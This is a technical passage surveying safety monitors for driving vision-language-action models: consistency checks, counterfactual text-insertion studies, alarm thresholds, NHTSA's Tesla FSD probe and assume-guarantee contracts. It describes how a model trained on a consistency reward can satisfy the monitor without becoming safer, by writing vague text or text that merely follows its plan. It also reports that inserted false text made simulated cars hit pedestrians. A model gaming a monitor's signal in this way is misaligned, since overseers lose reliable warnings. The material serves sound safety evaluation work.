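Most of the judges are too slow. Alpamayo outputs ten plans a second, and in the pedestrian scene the car has to start braking within 1.1 seconds. DeepSeek's median verdict would arrive more than a second and a half after the collision. Jev 1.14 is fast because it returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text, but it raised the most false alarms of the four judges. The judges' times exclude preparing the lane data and the time the driving model takes to write its own text.

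Requiring two inconsistent plans in a row adds only a tenth of a second of delay if the judge keeps up. With Qwen as judge, this rule raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60. Yu and colleagues suggest a strict threshold when the response is disruptive, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and a loose one when the system only logs the plan for review.

They scored recorded pairs, so no alarm changed how a car drove. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did test a monitor in closed loop, on LMDrive, a model that receives its instructions and hazard warnings as text. They first rewrote this text to link each instruction to the hazards that affect it, for example by adding to "turn left" that the car must yield to a pedestrian 12 metres away. This raised the original model's driving score in CARLA by 31%. They then added a monitor that checks for direction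 conflicts as the car approaches a junction.

The monitor never detected a conflict on the 16 test routes, yet adding it lowered the score of the model with the rewritten input. The safety layer limited the control commands even when there was no alarm, which cut short evasive manoeuvres. Counting only alarms would have missed this effect, so the test should include a version with the conflict check switched off and the rest of the safety layer running.

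### Does the text influence the plan?

The model's written reasoning and its plan can agree because the plan follows the text, or because both respond to the same images. Which explanation is correct determines which faults a comparison can reveal. Researchers test whether the plan follows the text by replacing the text and leaving everything else unchanged. Editing a latent representation similarly tests whether the planner uses decoded perception.

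Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 by replacing the text each model wrote and checking whether its plan changed. As a control, they removed each model's own text and reinserted it, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments. ORION's texts and actions agreed more often than Alpamayo's, but the meaning of ORION's text did not matter. Inserting a text that had previously accompanied braking shortened its plan in 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same text with its words in random order had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the plan by 0.85 metres.

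Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning. Nguyen and colleagues inserted texts about obstacles while the car drove along an empty road.

| Text inserted | Change in the distance planned for the next 2 s | Change in the distance driven after 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0 m | −0.6 m (within the margin of error) |
| Accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.2 m (within the margin of error) |
| Brake for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −14.9 m |
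| Brake for a car | −0.39 m | −20.1 m |

They then placed a real obstacle in the simulated road and inserted a statement that the road was clear. The car always stopped without the inserted statement, but with it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the simulated car still stopped every time, apparently because the obstacle was too conspicuous for the text to override.

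A consistency monitor would have raised no alarm in the runs that ended in a collision, because the text and the plan agreed that the car should drive on. When the text strongly influences the plan, errors in the text carry over to the plan. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which errors in the text have little effect on how a model like ORION drives, but the text does not explain its driving.

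*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reports a weaker link for the same three models and a fourth, AutoVLA. Its researchers negated the stated decision, reversed it or swapped in one from another scene, and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The changes in the plan were small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also used an image-editing model to remove the object named in the text as the reason for a manoeuvre, then had the driving model write its reasoning and plan again. Overall, they judged the coupling between text and driving to be weak.

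The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Alpamayo learned from real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that CARLA's artificial images probably weaken its vision and exaggerate the influence of the text, whereas the counterfactual study edited images from real recordings. The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. An inserted text that shortens a two-second plan by 0.35 metres looks minor in a single comparison, but a car that follows such plans for 5.9 seconds falls 15 metres behind.

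The quality of a model's explanations is a poor guide for choosing a model. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which road users and signals affect the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was statistically uncorrelated with trajectory accuracy, although a comparison of so few models could miss a modest link.

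### Alarms on a change in the text

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenarios, then again with artificial noise, fog, darkness or glare in the images, and compared the reasoning it wrote. They counted the reasoning as changed if a single word differed, which happened in 34% of the 15,968 disturbed runs. In those runs, the plan deviated from the undisturbed one by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reasoning stayed the same.

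Each of these distances is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 waypoints, so it is eight times the typical gap at a single waypoint. The typical gaps are about 2.7 and 0.5 metres. The study's threshold for an unsafe deviation, 5 metres, corresponds to only about 0.6 metres per waypoint. The model's average error on undisturbed images was 2 metres.

By this definition, raising an alarm whenever the text changed caught 65% of the unsafe deviations, with a false alarm on 10% of the other runs. It worked best under mild noise, where it caught 79% with 4% false alarms. Under the heaviest noise it caught 63%, with 27% false alarms. Darkness changed 39% of the texts but added only 5 centimetres to the plan's average error. The model also wrote that the lane ahead was clear just as confidently when the images were badly corrupted.

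A moving car has no undisturbed version of its camera images, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't claim that their alarm could run on the road. They suggest comparing the texts the model writes for successive frames, or training a small classifier that uses the text to predict large deviations. Comparing successive texts would have the same problem as comparing successive plans, because a pedestrian who steps out should change both.

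The researchers describe the link between text and plan as a correlation, and their use of a fixed random seed may have inflated it. Alpamayo draws random numbers first to write its text and then to generate its plan, so changing the length of the text may change the starting noise for the plan.

### Training on the signal that the monitor reads

NVIDIA designed a reinforcement-learning stage for Alpamayo-R1 that rewards the model when the manoeuvre in its text matches the one in its plan. The counterfactual study reports that the released R1 weights have not been through reinforcement learning, but Alpamayo 1.5 has. The inserted texts affected 1.5's plans three to five times as much as R1's. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, although 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

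The reward makes inconsistency rarer, but a model can earn it in several ways. The plan may start to follow the text, as the developers want. The text may instead start to describe whatever the planner was going to do, or become so general that almost any plan satisfies it. All of these reduce the number of alarms, but the last two don't make any plan safer.

Yu and colleagues modelled their rule-based monitor on the matching procedure behind this reward, so it tests nearly the same thing that Alpamayo 1.5 learned to satisfy. The monitor found 9 of the 26 inconsistencies and 2 of the 9 unsafe plans. Its crude labels may explain many of the misses, but a builder should still expect little from a monitor that repeats the training reward.

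Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the reasoning written by the two versions differed and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The later version's plans were often closer to the human driver's path even when its reasoning was no better or was worse. The improvement in driving therefore came partly from changes that did not show up in the written reasoning.

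They also trained their own planner, with their critic as part of the reward. The critic tests five links, from the camera image through the description, justification and chosen manoeuvre to the plan. The table shows results on about 20,000 held-out scenarios from Germany.

| Training | Outputs with all links consistent | Average error of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
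| Reward for an accurate plan only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for an accurate plan and consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Part of the gain in consistency may be an artefact, because Gemini supplied the labels that trained the critic and also scored the final result. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose plan really follows from its text must pass all five tests, but a model can also pass them all and still compute its plan without using the text.

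In a test with artificial hazards inserted into 66 scenes, the new planner reacted correctly in both text and plan in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), against 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, Alpamayo's written reasoning called for yielding to a fallen cyclist, but its plan was to steer without slowing down. Consistency training therefore still leaves mismatches that a monitor could catch.

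Anyone buying such a model should ask whether its training rewarded agreement between text and plan, and how the reward measured it. The monitor should use evidence that the reward did not, such as lane offsets or a separate object list. Running the monitor on the model before and after that training stage would show whether it still flags the same share of unsafe plans. A fall in the number of alarms would not be enough to tell. The figures for Alpamayo 1.5 may also be out of date, since NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026.

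## Setting alarm thresholds and measuring how well a monitor works

A monitor can't protect anyone until an engineer decides which score should make the car brake. Test results alone aren't enough to choose this threshold, because one that performs well on a test set full of near-collisions can produce thousands of false alarms for every correct one on the road, where near-collisions are rare.

### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

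Precision depends on the recall *r*, the false positive rate *f* (the share of harmless moments that set off an alarm) and the share π of moments that are dangerous:

precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

On the nuScenes recordings, where 8.09% of moments were dangerous, the geometry version of RiskMonitor attached to UniAD had 63.1% precision at 50% recall. Out of 10,000 such moments, 809 would be dangerous, and the monitor would catch about 405 of them. At 63.1% precision, it would raise about 641 alarms in total, of which about 237 would be false. Since 9,191 of the moments would be harmless, the false positive rate is about 2.6%.

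Suppose that on ordinary roads one frame in 100,000 is dangerous, or about one every 14 hours of driving at two frames a second. Ten million frames would then contain 100 dangerous ones. The monitor would catch 50 of them and raise about 257,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 5,150 would be real.

Xiong and colleagues also tested the monitor in the NeuroNCAP simulator, where half the moments were dangerous. Precision at 50% recall was 95.0%, but the false positive rate calculated from these figures is almost the same as on the recordings.

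| Setting | Share of moments that are dangerous | False positive rate | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP | 50.4% | 2.7% | 95% |
| nuScenes | 8.1% | 2.6% | 63% |
| Assumed road, one frame in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Assumed road, one frame in 100,000 | 0.001% | 2.6% | 0.02% |

The last two rows assume that the false positive rate carries over to other roads, but it may be lower on an empty motorway than in city traffic. The rate is also uncertain because the confidence interval for the 63.1% runs from 40.8% to 87.9%. This corresponds to false positive rates from about 6.4%, where one alarm in 12,800 is real, to 0.6%, where one in 1,200 is. For half the alarms to be real at this rarity, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in 200,000 harmless frames, or about 28 hours of driving.

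### What a lower threshold costs

The same test gives precision at two other levels of recall, which shows what an engineer pays for catching more.

| Recall | Precision on nuScenes | False positive rate | Real alarms if one frame in 100,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92.6% | 0.2% | 1 in 700 |
| 50% | 63.1% | 2.6% | 1 in 5,150 |
| 70% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 1 in 14,850 |

On the assumed road, raising recall from 30% to 50% adds about 11,800 false alarms for each extra dangerous frame caught, and raising it from 50% to 70% adds about 39,000. That may be acceptable if an alarm only saves a recording, but if it brakes the car to a standstill, even the threshold for 30% recall produces far too many false alarms.

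For their braking test, Xiong and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the recall minus the false positive rate. J doesn't account for how rare danger is. If one frame in 100,000 is dangerous, maximising J means accepting up to 100,000 false alarms to catch one more dangerous frame, and the 70% row of the table has a higher J than the other two. The choice was reasonable in a simulator where half the moments were dangerous, but the threshold should not be used unchanged in a car.

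### Filtering over time

A common remedy is to act only when several checks in a short period agree. Take a monitor that runs ten times a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour and raises 36 false alarms. If three of the last five checks must agree, and errors are independent from one check to the next, the probability of a false alarm in any group of five is

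10·p³·(1 − p)² + 5·p⁴·(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.00000001 for p = 0.001

Multiplied by 36,000, this gives at most one false alarm in about 2,800 hours.

Assuming that checks are independent also makes the filter look good on real hazards. If the monitor flags a hazard in 90% of its checks, at least three of five checks will flag it 99% of the time. But if the monitor flags the hazard in only 30% of its checks, the filter lowers detection to 16%. Under this assumption, the filter improves detection only when the monitor flags a hazard in more than half of its checks.

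Errors are not independent, so false checks can come in runs. Successive frames are almost identical, and a reflection in a shop window looks much the same a tenth of a second later. Many driving models also carry features or tracked objects over from earlier frames, so a phantom object can persist inside the network. A wrong lane on the map stays wrong every time the car passes.

| Share of false checks that come in one-second runs | False alarms without a filter | False alarms with three of five |
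|---|---|---|
| None | 36 an hour | 1 in 2,800 hours |
| 1% | 36 an hour | 1 in 28 hours |
| 10% | 33 an hour | 1 in 2.8 hours |
| All | 3.6 an hour | 3.6 an hour |

If one false check in ten belongs to such a run, the real rate is a thousand times the rate calculated under independence. The engineer can test for this on recorded harmless drives by counting how often a false check follows another false check. If errors were independent, 0.1% of false checks would be followed by another. If 30% are, the formula doesn't apply, and the engineer has to replay the drives through the filter and count the alarms.

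### The time available to react

Each extra check also uses up distance. The distance a car needs from the moment a hazard becomes visible is

distance = v·(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v² / 2a

Here *v* is the speed, *a* the braking rate, *t*₁ the time to process the images and run the monitor, *t*₂ the time the filter takes, and *t*₃ the time the brakes take to build up force. With ten checks a second and a three-of-five rule, the third agreeing check comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first. The table assumes 0.2 seconds for each of the three delays.

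| Speed | Travelled before braking | Total at 6 m/s² | Total at 4 m/s² (wet road) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 11 m | 14 m |
| 50 km/h | 8 m | 24 m | 32 m |
| 80 km/h | 13 m | 54 m | 75 m |
| 120 km/h | 20 m | 113 m | 159 m |

In the scene with the pedestrian behind the van, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop and has 22.7. That leaves about half a second to spare, enough time for the monitor to wait for five more agreeing checks. A monitor that runs only twice a second makes its third check a full second after its first, so the car would start braking 1.4 seconds after the pedestrian appears and hit her at almost 6 metres a second.

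The braking term is worth testing on the real vehicle, because a car can need more room to stop than the formula gives. For example, NeuroNCAP's stopping controller brakes less hard as the car slows, so the car travels farther before it stops.

The required number of agreeing checks can vary with the predicted time to collision. If the monitor predicts a collision in three seconds, it can wait for five or six more checks. If it predicts one in a second, a single check with a high score may have to be enough. The engineer needs to count false alarms separately for each rule, because the single-check rule will produce most of the needless braking.

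### What counts as a dangerous moment

Every figure so far depends on how testers label a moment as dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile industrial robot whose safety objective is not to collide with a person. Engineers made this objective checkable by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser sensed. Ferreira and colleagues consider it much harder to write such a requirement for systems that depend on learned perception, and warn that a rule written directly on raw sensor data can be too conservative to use.

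Testers of driving models mostly choose among three labels, and each one distorts the result in its own way.

| A plan counts as a failure if | What the label gets wrong |
|---|---|
| It strays more than a set distance from the path a human drove | Waiting behind a stopped van counts as a failure if the human passed it, while a plan that clips the van's corner may lie only a metre from a safe one |
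| It comes too close to where another road user went | The result depends on the margin, and the recorded road users cannot react to the plan |
| It touches or crosses the edge of the road | It needs an accurate map and covers no collisions with road users |

A monitor for collisions therefore needs the second label, and a monitor for road departures needs the third. Merging the two labels hides the weaker result, and so does pooling turns with straight driving. RiskMonitor's label includes close passes, so a threshold tuned to it may make the car brake for a cyclist it would have passed safely.

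A label should also count an alarm as a detection only if it comes while the fallback can still prevent the collision. Xiong and colleagues count any alarm up to the end of a dangerous episode, even one that comes when the car can no longer stop. Under the stricter label, an alarm that triggered the brakes 1.2 seconds after the pedestrian appeared in the earlier scene would count as a miss.

### Splitting the data and stating the uncertainty

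Each drive has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Splitting frames at random puts near-copies of the same moment in both, so the monitor can score well by recognising the scene. Even splitting by drive takes care in NeuroNCAP, because its 20 test combinations draw on only 14 recorded scenes, one of which appears in all three scenario types. Xiong and colleagues therefore divided the scenes into five groups, trained on three, set the threshold on a fourth, and tested on the fifth, rotating the groups so that every scene served once as test data.

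Setting the threshold requires data separate from the test set. For the event counts on nuScenes, Xiong and colleagues instead set each threshold on the test drives, so that every monitor had exactly the same false alarm rate and the comparison was fair. An engineer who fixes a threshold in advance can't expect to match the intended rate so precisely on new roads.

Uncertainty also has to be calculated by scene. Xiong and colleagues drew 150 scenes at random, with replacement, from the 150 test scenes and recalculated every result. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the values for each result as its confidence interval. The interval for the 63.1% precision is 47 percentage points wide. It would be about 11 points wide if the roughly 300 alarms behind that figure were independent. The alarms carry about as much information as 16 independent ones.

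A test can have many frames but few scenes. The NeuroNCAP test contained 28,025 moments from 2,439 runs, but only 14 scenes. The geometry version of the learned monitor had an AUROC 7.4 points higher than the simple overlap rule. The interval for this difference runs from −0.9 to 14.4 points, so 14 scenes were too few to show that the learned monitor was better. Comparisons between monitors should use the difference on the same resampled scenes, as here, because two separate intervals can overlap even when one monitor is consistently better.

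### How many hours without an event

Testers often have to estimate the rate of a rare event from a test in which it never happened. If false alarms occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A test with no false alarms in *T* hours therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3/*T* per hour. The 50 minutes of nuScenes test driving could at best have supported a rate below 3.6 an hour. If any false alarms occur, supporting the same limit takes more driving.

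| Rate to be shown | Hours needed with no event | With one event | With two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 hours | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |

A fleet of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day collects 3,000 hours in three days and 300,000 in ten months. The monitor can run silently during these drives, without control of the brakes. But the count restarts whenever a software update changes the driving model or the monitor, and summer driving provides little evidence of how the monitor performs in fog.

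Misses are harder to bound because each test of the monitor needs a real hazard. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of hazards, testers must see it catch about 300 independent hazards in a row. If a car meets one hazard every 50 hours, that takes 15,000 hours of driving, and someone has to find the hazards in the recordings without relying on the monitor. Most testers will stage hazards in a simulator or on a test track, where the miss rate can differ from the rate on the road.

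### Combining several monitors

A car could run several of the comparisons at once, for example by checking its plan against decoded objects, a separate perception system and its previous plan. Suppose each monitor runs ten checks a second, misses 10% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, and that the monitors' errors are independent.

| Rule | Hazards missed | False alarms per hour |
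|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 36 |
| Either of two can trigger the brakes | 1% | 72 |
| Both of two must agree | 19% | 0.04 |
| Any of five can trigger the brakes | 0.001% | 180 |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.1 |

Shared errors remove much of the benefit of combining two monitors. If the monitors have 20% of their misses in common, the pair misses 2.6% of hazards instead of 1% when either can trigger the brakes. If they share 10% of their false alarms, requiring both to agree leaves 3.6 false alarms an hour, a hundred times the figure in the table.

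Requiring monitors to agree also fails when one of them can't detect the fault. Suppose the driving model misses a pedestrian. A monitor that uses a separate perception system raises an alarm, but one that checks against the model's own decoded objects finds no conflict. Requiring both to agree suppresses the correct alarm, even though the engineer added the first monitor for this situation. A majority rule is safe only among monitors that can detect the same faults.

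When any monitor can act alone, the limit on false alarms has to apply to all of them combined. If the car may brake needlessly once in 100 hours, each of five monitors is allowed only one false alarm in 500 hours, so each threshold has to be higher. A graded response eases this constraint. One alarm could make the car release the accelerator and prepare the brakes, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and a second alarm or a higher score could trigger full braking.

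### Tesla's camera monitor in reduced visibility

The best-documented dispute over alarm settings on public roads concerns a related kind of monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road with cameras alone and requires driver supervision. Its "degradation detection system" is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver, who is the fallback. The monitor checks the quality of the input rather than comparing two signals, but it raises the same questions about thresholds, delay and false alarms.

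The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. The agency wanted to know whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, and whether similar crashes had occurred. NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which records nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses. In each one, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

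A frame-by-frame score could count such a late warning as a correct alarm, but the warning is useless to a driver who needs more than a second to react. At 120 km/h, a reaction time of 1.2 seconds adds 40 metres to the distances calculated above, even if the driver is watching the road.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it. Even if the nine were a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 70%. NHTSA believes it may not know of every crash, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. Nine is therefore a minimum, and the monitor's miss rate cannot be calculated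 from it.

The regulator's next set of questions covers much of what an engineer would need to judge the monitor. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, it requested

- the time from the first appearance of an obscured view to its recognition, from detection to the driver alert, and from the alert to disengagement;
- the time between the last visibility alert and each crash;
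- the classification threshold and the counts of true and false alarms, correct silences and misses, for two versions of the monitor;
- every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, with any effect on misses;
- monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply the denominator for a rate.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. In the letter, NHTSA also asked for the reasons and for any tests of how well drivers notice the new version. The crash reports suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. An alert that the driver overlooks has the same effect as a missed detection, so evaluating a monitor with a human fallback requires measuring the driver response rate as well as recall.

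Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question on false detections to 23 September after Tesla asked for more time to compile the supporting studies. The public may learn little from the answers, because nearly all of the 55 documents then on the case page were fully redacted or were requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

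The case is now at the engineering analysis stage, which NHTSA opens when it has enough evidence that a defect may be real and significant. The first stage covered about 2.4 million vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, reports that the case now covers about 3.2 million. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or a closure.

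## Whether assume-guarantee arguments still hold without a perception interface

Recall and false alarm rates describe a monitor, but a manufacturer has to argue that the whole car is safe. Engineers usually build this argument by joining a contract for perception to one for planning. An end-to-end driving model without perception outputs has no interface where the two can be joined. The argument can still work if the contracts are joined at the model's planned trajectory instead, but it then covers fewer hazards.

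### How contracts combine

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, a tool for calculating with contracts, define a contract as a pair (*A*, *G*) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component *M* fulfils the contract if

*M* together with *E* satisfies *G*, for every environment *E* that satisfies *A*.

An assume-guarantee contract requires nothing of a component when the assumption is false, so a perception system whose contract assumes clear weather can miss every pedestrian in fog without violating it.

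To combine perception with planning, an engineer needs three statements:

- perception: if *A*₁ holds, then *G*₁ holds;
- planning: if *A*₂ holds, then *G*₂ holds;
- the link between them: *G*₁ implies *A*₂.

So if *A*₁ holds, *G*₂ holds. For example, a car travelling at 11 metres a second that takes 0.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 5.5 + 10.1 = 15.6 metres.

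| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | There is no fog | It reports any pedestrian standing in the lane within 50 m, with a distance error of at most 2 m |
| Planning | The reported distance is wrong by at most 2 m | The car responds by a reported distance of 17.6 m and stops before it reaches her |
| Both together | There is no fog | The car stops before it reaches a pedestrian standing in the lane |

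When the reported distance is 17.6 metres, the true distance is at least 15.6 metres, which is exactly what the car needs to stop. If fog raises the error from 2 metres to 3, the car may respond at a true distance of 14.6 metres and hit the person ahead at 3.4 metres a second.

The combined contract does not mention the reported distance. Pacti enforces this by letting an assumption refer only to a component's inputs, and a guarantee only to its inputs and outputs. The full formula for the combined assumption is

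(*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂) ∨ (*A*₁ ∧ ¬*G*₁) ∨ (*A*₂ ∧ ¬*G*₂)

The last two terms cover cases where a component breaks its own contract. Pacti uses them to simplify the first term and then drops them.

One practical benefit is that changing a component requires new evidence only for that component, as Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in their paper on *ScenicProver*, a tool for verifying systems with learned components.

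Driving is a feedback loop, which adds a complication. The plan changes the car's speed and position, which changes what the cameras see, so perception's assumption can depend on planning's guarantee while planning's assumption depends on perception's guarantee. Pacti does not combine two components in this situation. Engineers usually avoid the circularity by arguing forward in time that if the car is safe now and perception is correct now, the car will also be safe at the next step.

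### The step that fails

An end-to-end model doesn't report the distance to a pedestrian, so an engineer can't write a perception guarantee about that distance to support planning's assumption. The engineer can only write a single contract from the camera image to the plan: if the image shows a pedestrian standing in the lane within 50 metres, the plan stops the car before it reaches her.

Engineers can check the guarantee in this contract with arithmetic on the waypoints, but the assumption is hard to specify. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani et al., 2019) explains that nobody has an exact description of what a pedestrian looks like across all weather, camera angles and light. Few of the possible grids of pixel values make sense as images, and no formula separates those from the rest. A method that could find every pedestrian in any image without error would have solved perception. Engineers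 can therefore test the contract on labelled images, but they can't prove it for all images.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest writing the assumption about a simulator's settings instead. The simulator *g* turns a scene description *s*, which lists the pedestrians and their positions, into an image, and the network *f* turns the image into an output. The requirement is then

for every *s*: Φ(*s*, *f*(*g*(*s*)))

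Here Φ can refer to the pedestrians because *s* contains them. A toy network has been verified in this way. The proof has to include the simulator, and a realistic one could have thousands or millions of variables. The result also holds only for pedestrians as the simulator draws them.

### A contract on the network's internal layers

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) place the missing perception interface inside the network. They studied an Audi network that computed the car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images and served as a backup for another system. One requirement was that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

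1. Choose a layer near the output and train a small additional network, the input characterizer, to read that layer and decide whether the road bends right. People label the training images.
2. Record the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the layer reaches on the training data. These limits form a box.
3. Ask a solver whether any point in the box makes the characterizer answer yes while the remaining layers output a waypoint on the far left.
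4. If no such point exists, accept the proof for every image whose values fall inside the box. While the car drives, a monitor checks this condition and gives a warning when a value falls outside.

The solver handles only the last few layers, which makes the task feasible for a network with millions of neurons. Those layers were piecewise linear, which exact solvers need. Newer planners that use attention or generate a plan from random noise do not have this form, so the method would need a different solver or an approximation.

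The box can be too loose to prove anything. If two neurons always rise and fall together between 0 and 1, the box still contains the corner where one is 0 and the other is 1. No image has produced that combination, but the solver may find a violation there. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also recorded limits on the difference between neighbouring neurons.

Using data from a section of the A9 motorway in Germany, Cheng and colleagues proved the requirement about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right, and they suspect the problem lies in the network itself. They also failed to characterize traffic in the adjacent lanes, because the trained classifier did little better than chance. They suggest that a network that outputs only a waypoint discards unrelated information by its last layers.

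That failure matters for the pedestrian behind the van, because if the late layers hold no trace of her, there is no characterizer and no contract. Even a working characterizer can miss images. Let γ be the share of all images in which the property is present but the characterizer answers no. Cheng and colleagues claim their result with probability 1 − γ, provided the network's output was safe for any training images the characterizer missed. Suppose 1% of images show a pedestrian in the lane and the characterizer misses a tenth of them. Then γ is 0.1% and the guarantee is 99.9%, but the proof doesn't cover one in ten of the pedestrian images.

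The driving model has probably missed her in those images too, since the characterizer and the planning layers read the same values. Those values may also look like the ones an ordinary empty road produces, in which case they would stay inside the box and the monitor would give no warning.

### A contract on a decoded quantity

Other researchers describe how wrong perception may be and leave the network's interior alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a map *M* from the true state *x*, such as the true distance to a pedestrian, to the set of estimates that perception may output. It has to meet two conditions:

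- conformance: in every state and environment covered, perception's estimate lies in *M*(*x*);
- correctness: the system stays safe if perception outputs any value in *M*(*x*).

If both hold, the real system is safe. In the numerical case above, *M*(*x*) is the range from *x* − 2 to *x* + 2 metres. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the physics of the vehicle, but they can only test conformance. If a share p̂ of *n* independent samples conforms, the true share *p* satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

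*p* ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the last term is 1.9 percentage points, so the formula would support a conformance of at most 98.1% even if every sample conformed. Supporting 99.9% conformance would take about 3.5 million samples, or only about 6,900 with a tighter formula for tests without any violation.

Li and colleagues applied the idea to an aircraft landing by camera from 2,300 metres out and to a drone flying through a series of gates. Their algorithm narrows the range of environments until it completes the proof or finds a counterexample. It can identify dangerous conditions such as a low sun, which an engineer can exclude in the contract's assumption.

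A perception contract is hard to use while driving because it starts from the true state, which the car does not know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, reverse it. For an estimate *y*, they collect all the states that could have produced it:

*M*⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* : *y* ∈ *M*(*x*)}

The system then picks the riskiest of these states, such as the one closest to the vehicle ahead, and the controller acts as if it were the true state. Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe if perception conforms to the contract, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any control that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

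The CARLA tests used a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from a vehicle ahead, in 54 combinations of three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the learned perception. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and added an average of 2.8% to the driving time.

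| Steering controller | Unsafe runs without the correction | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (aims at a point ahead) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (uses heading and offset from the path) | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues found broken conformance in the logs of all 12 runs that they could not recover. They had learned the set *M*⁻¹ from about 5,000 samples. It contained the true state in 91.2% of the test data, so the proof doesn't apply to the other 8.8%. Some of the recovered runs probably included such moments too, and stayed safe because the correction is conservative.

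The results also differ sharply between controllers, although the perception networks were the same. This is probably because each controller steers the car into different states, and the estimates are worse in some of them. A new planner can therefore break the perception contract even if perception has not changed, which limits the benefit of replacing one component at a time.

The method depends on a controller that reads only the estimates, in this case the heading, the offset from the lane's centre and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Correcting the distance therefore changes how the car brakes. An end-to-end planner often doesn't read the decoded distance, and in those cases correcting it doesn't change the plan. PARA-Drive's planner did much worse when it had to read decoded boxes. A perception contract fits a monitor better, because a monitor acts on an object list.

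### An assumption derived from the rest of the system

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, work in the opposite direction. They leave the network out and calculate what the rest of the system needs from it. Let *M*₁ be the controller and the vehicle's motion, *M*₂ the sensors and the perception network, and *P* the safety requirement. Their rule is

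⟨*A*, *M*₁, *P*⟩ and ⟨true, *M*₂, *A*⟩ together give ⟨true, *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂, *P*⟩

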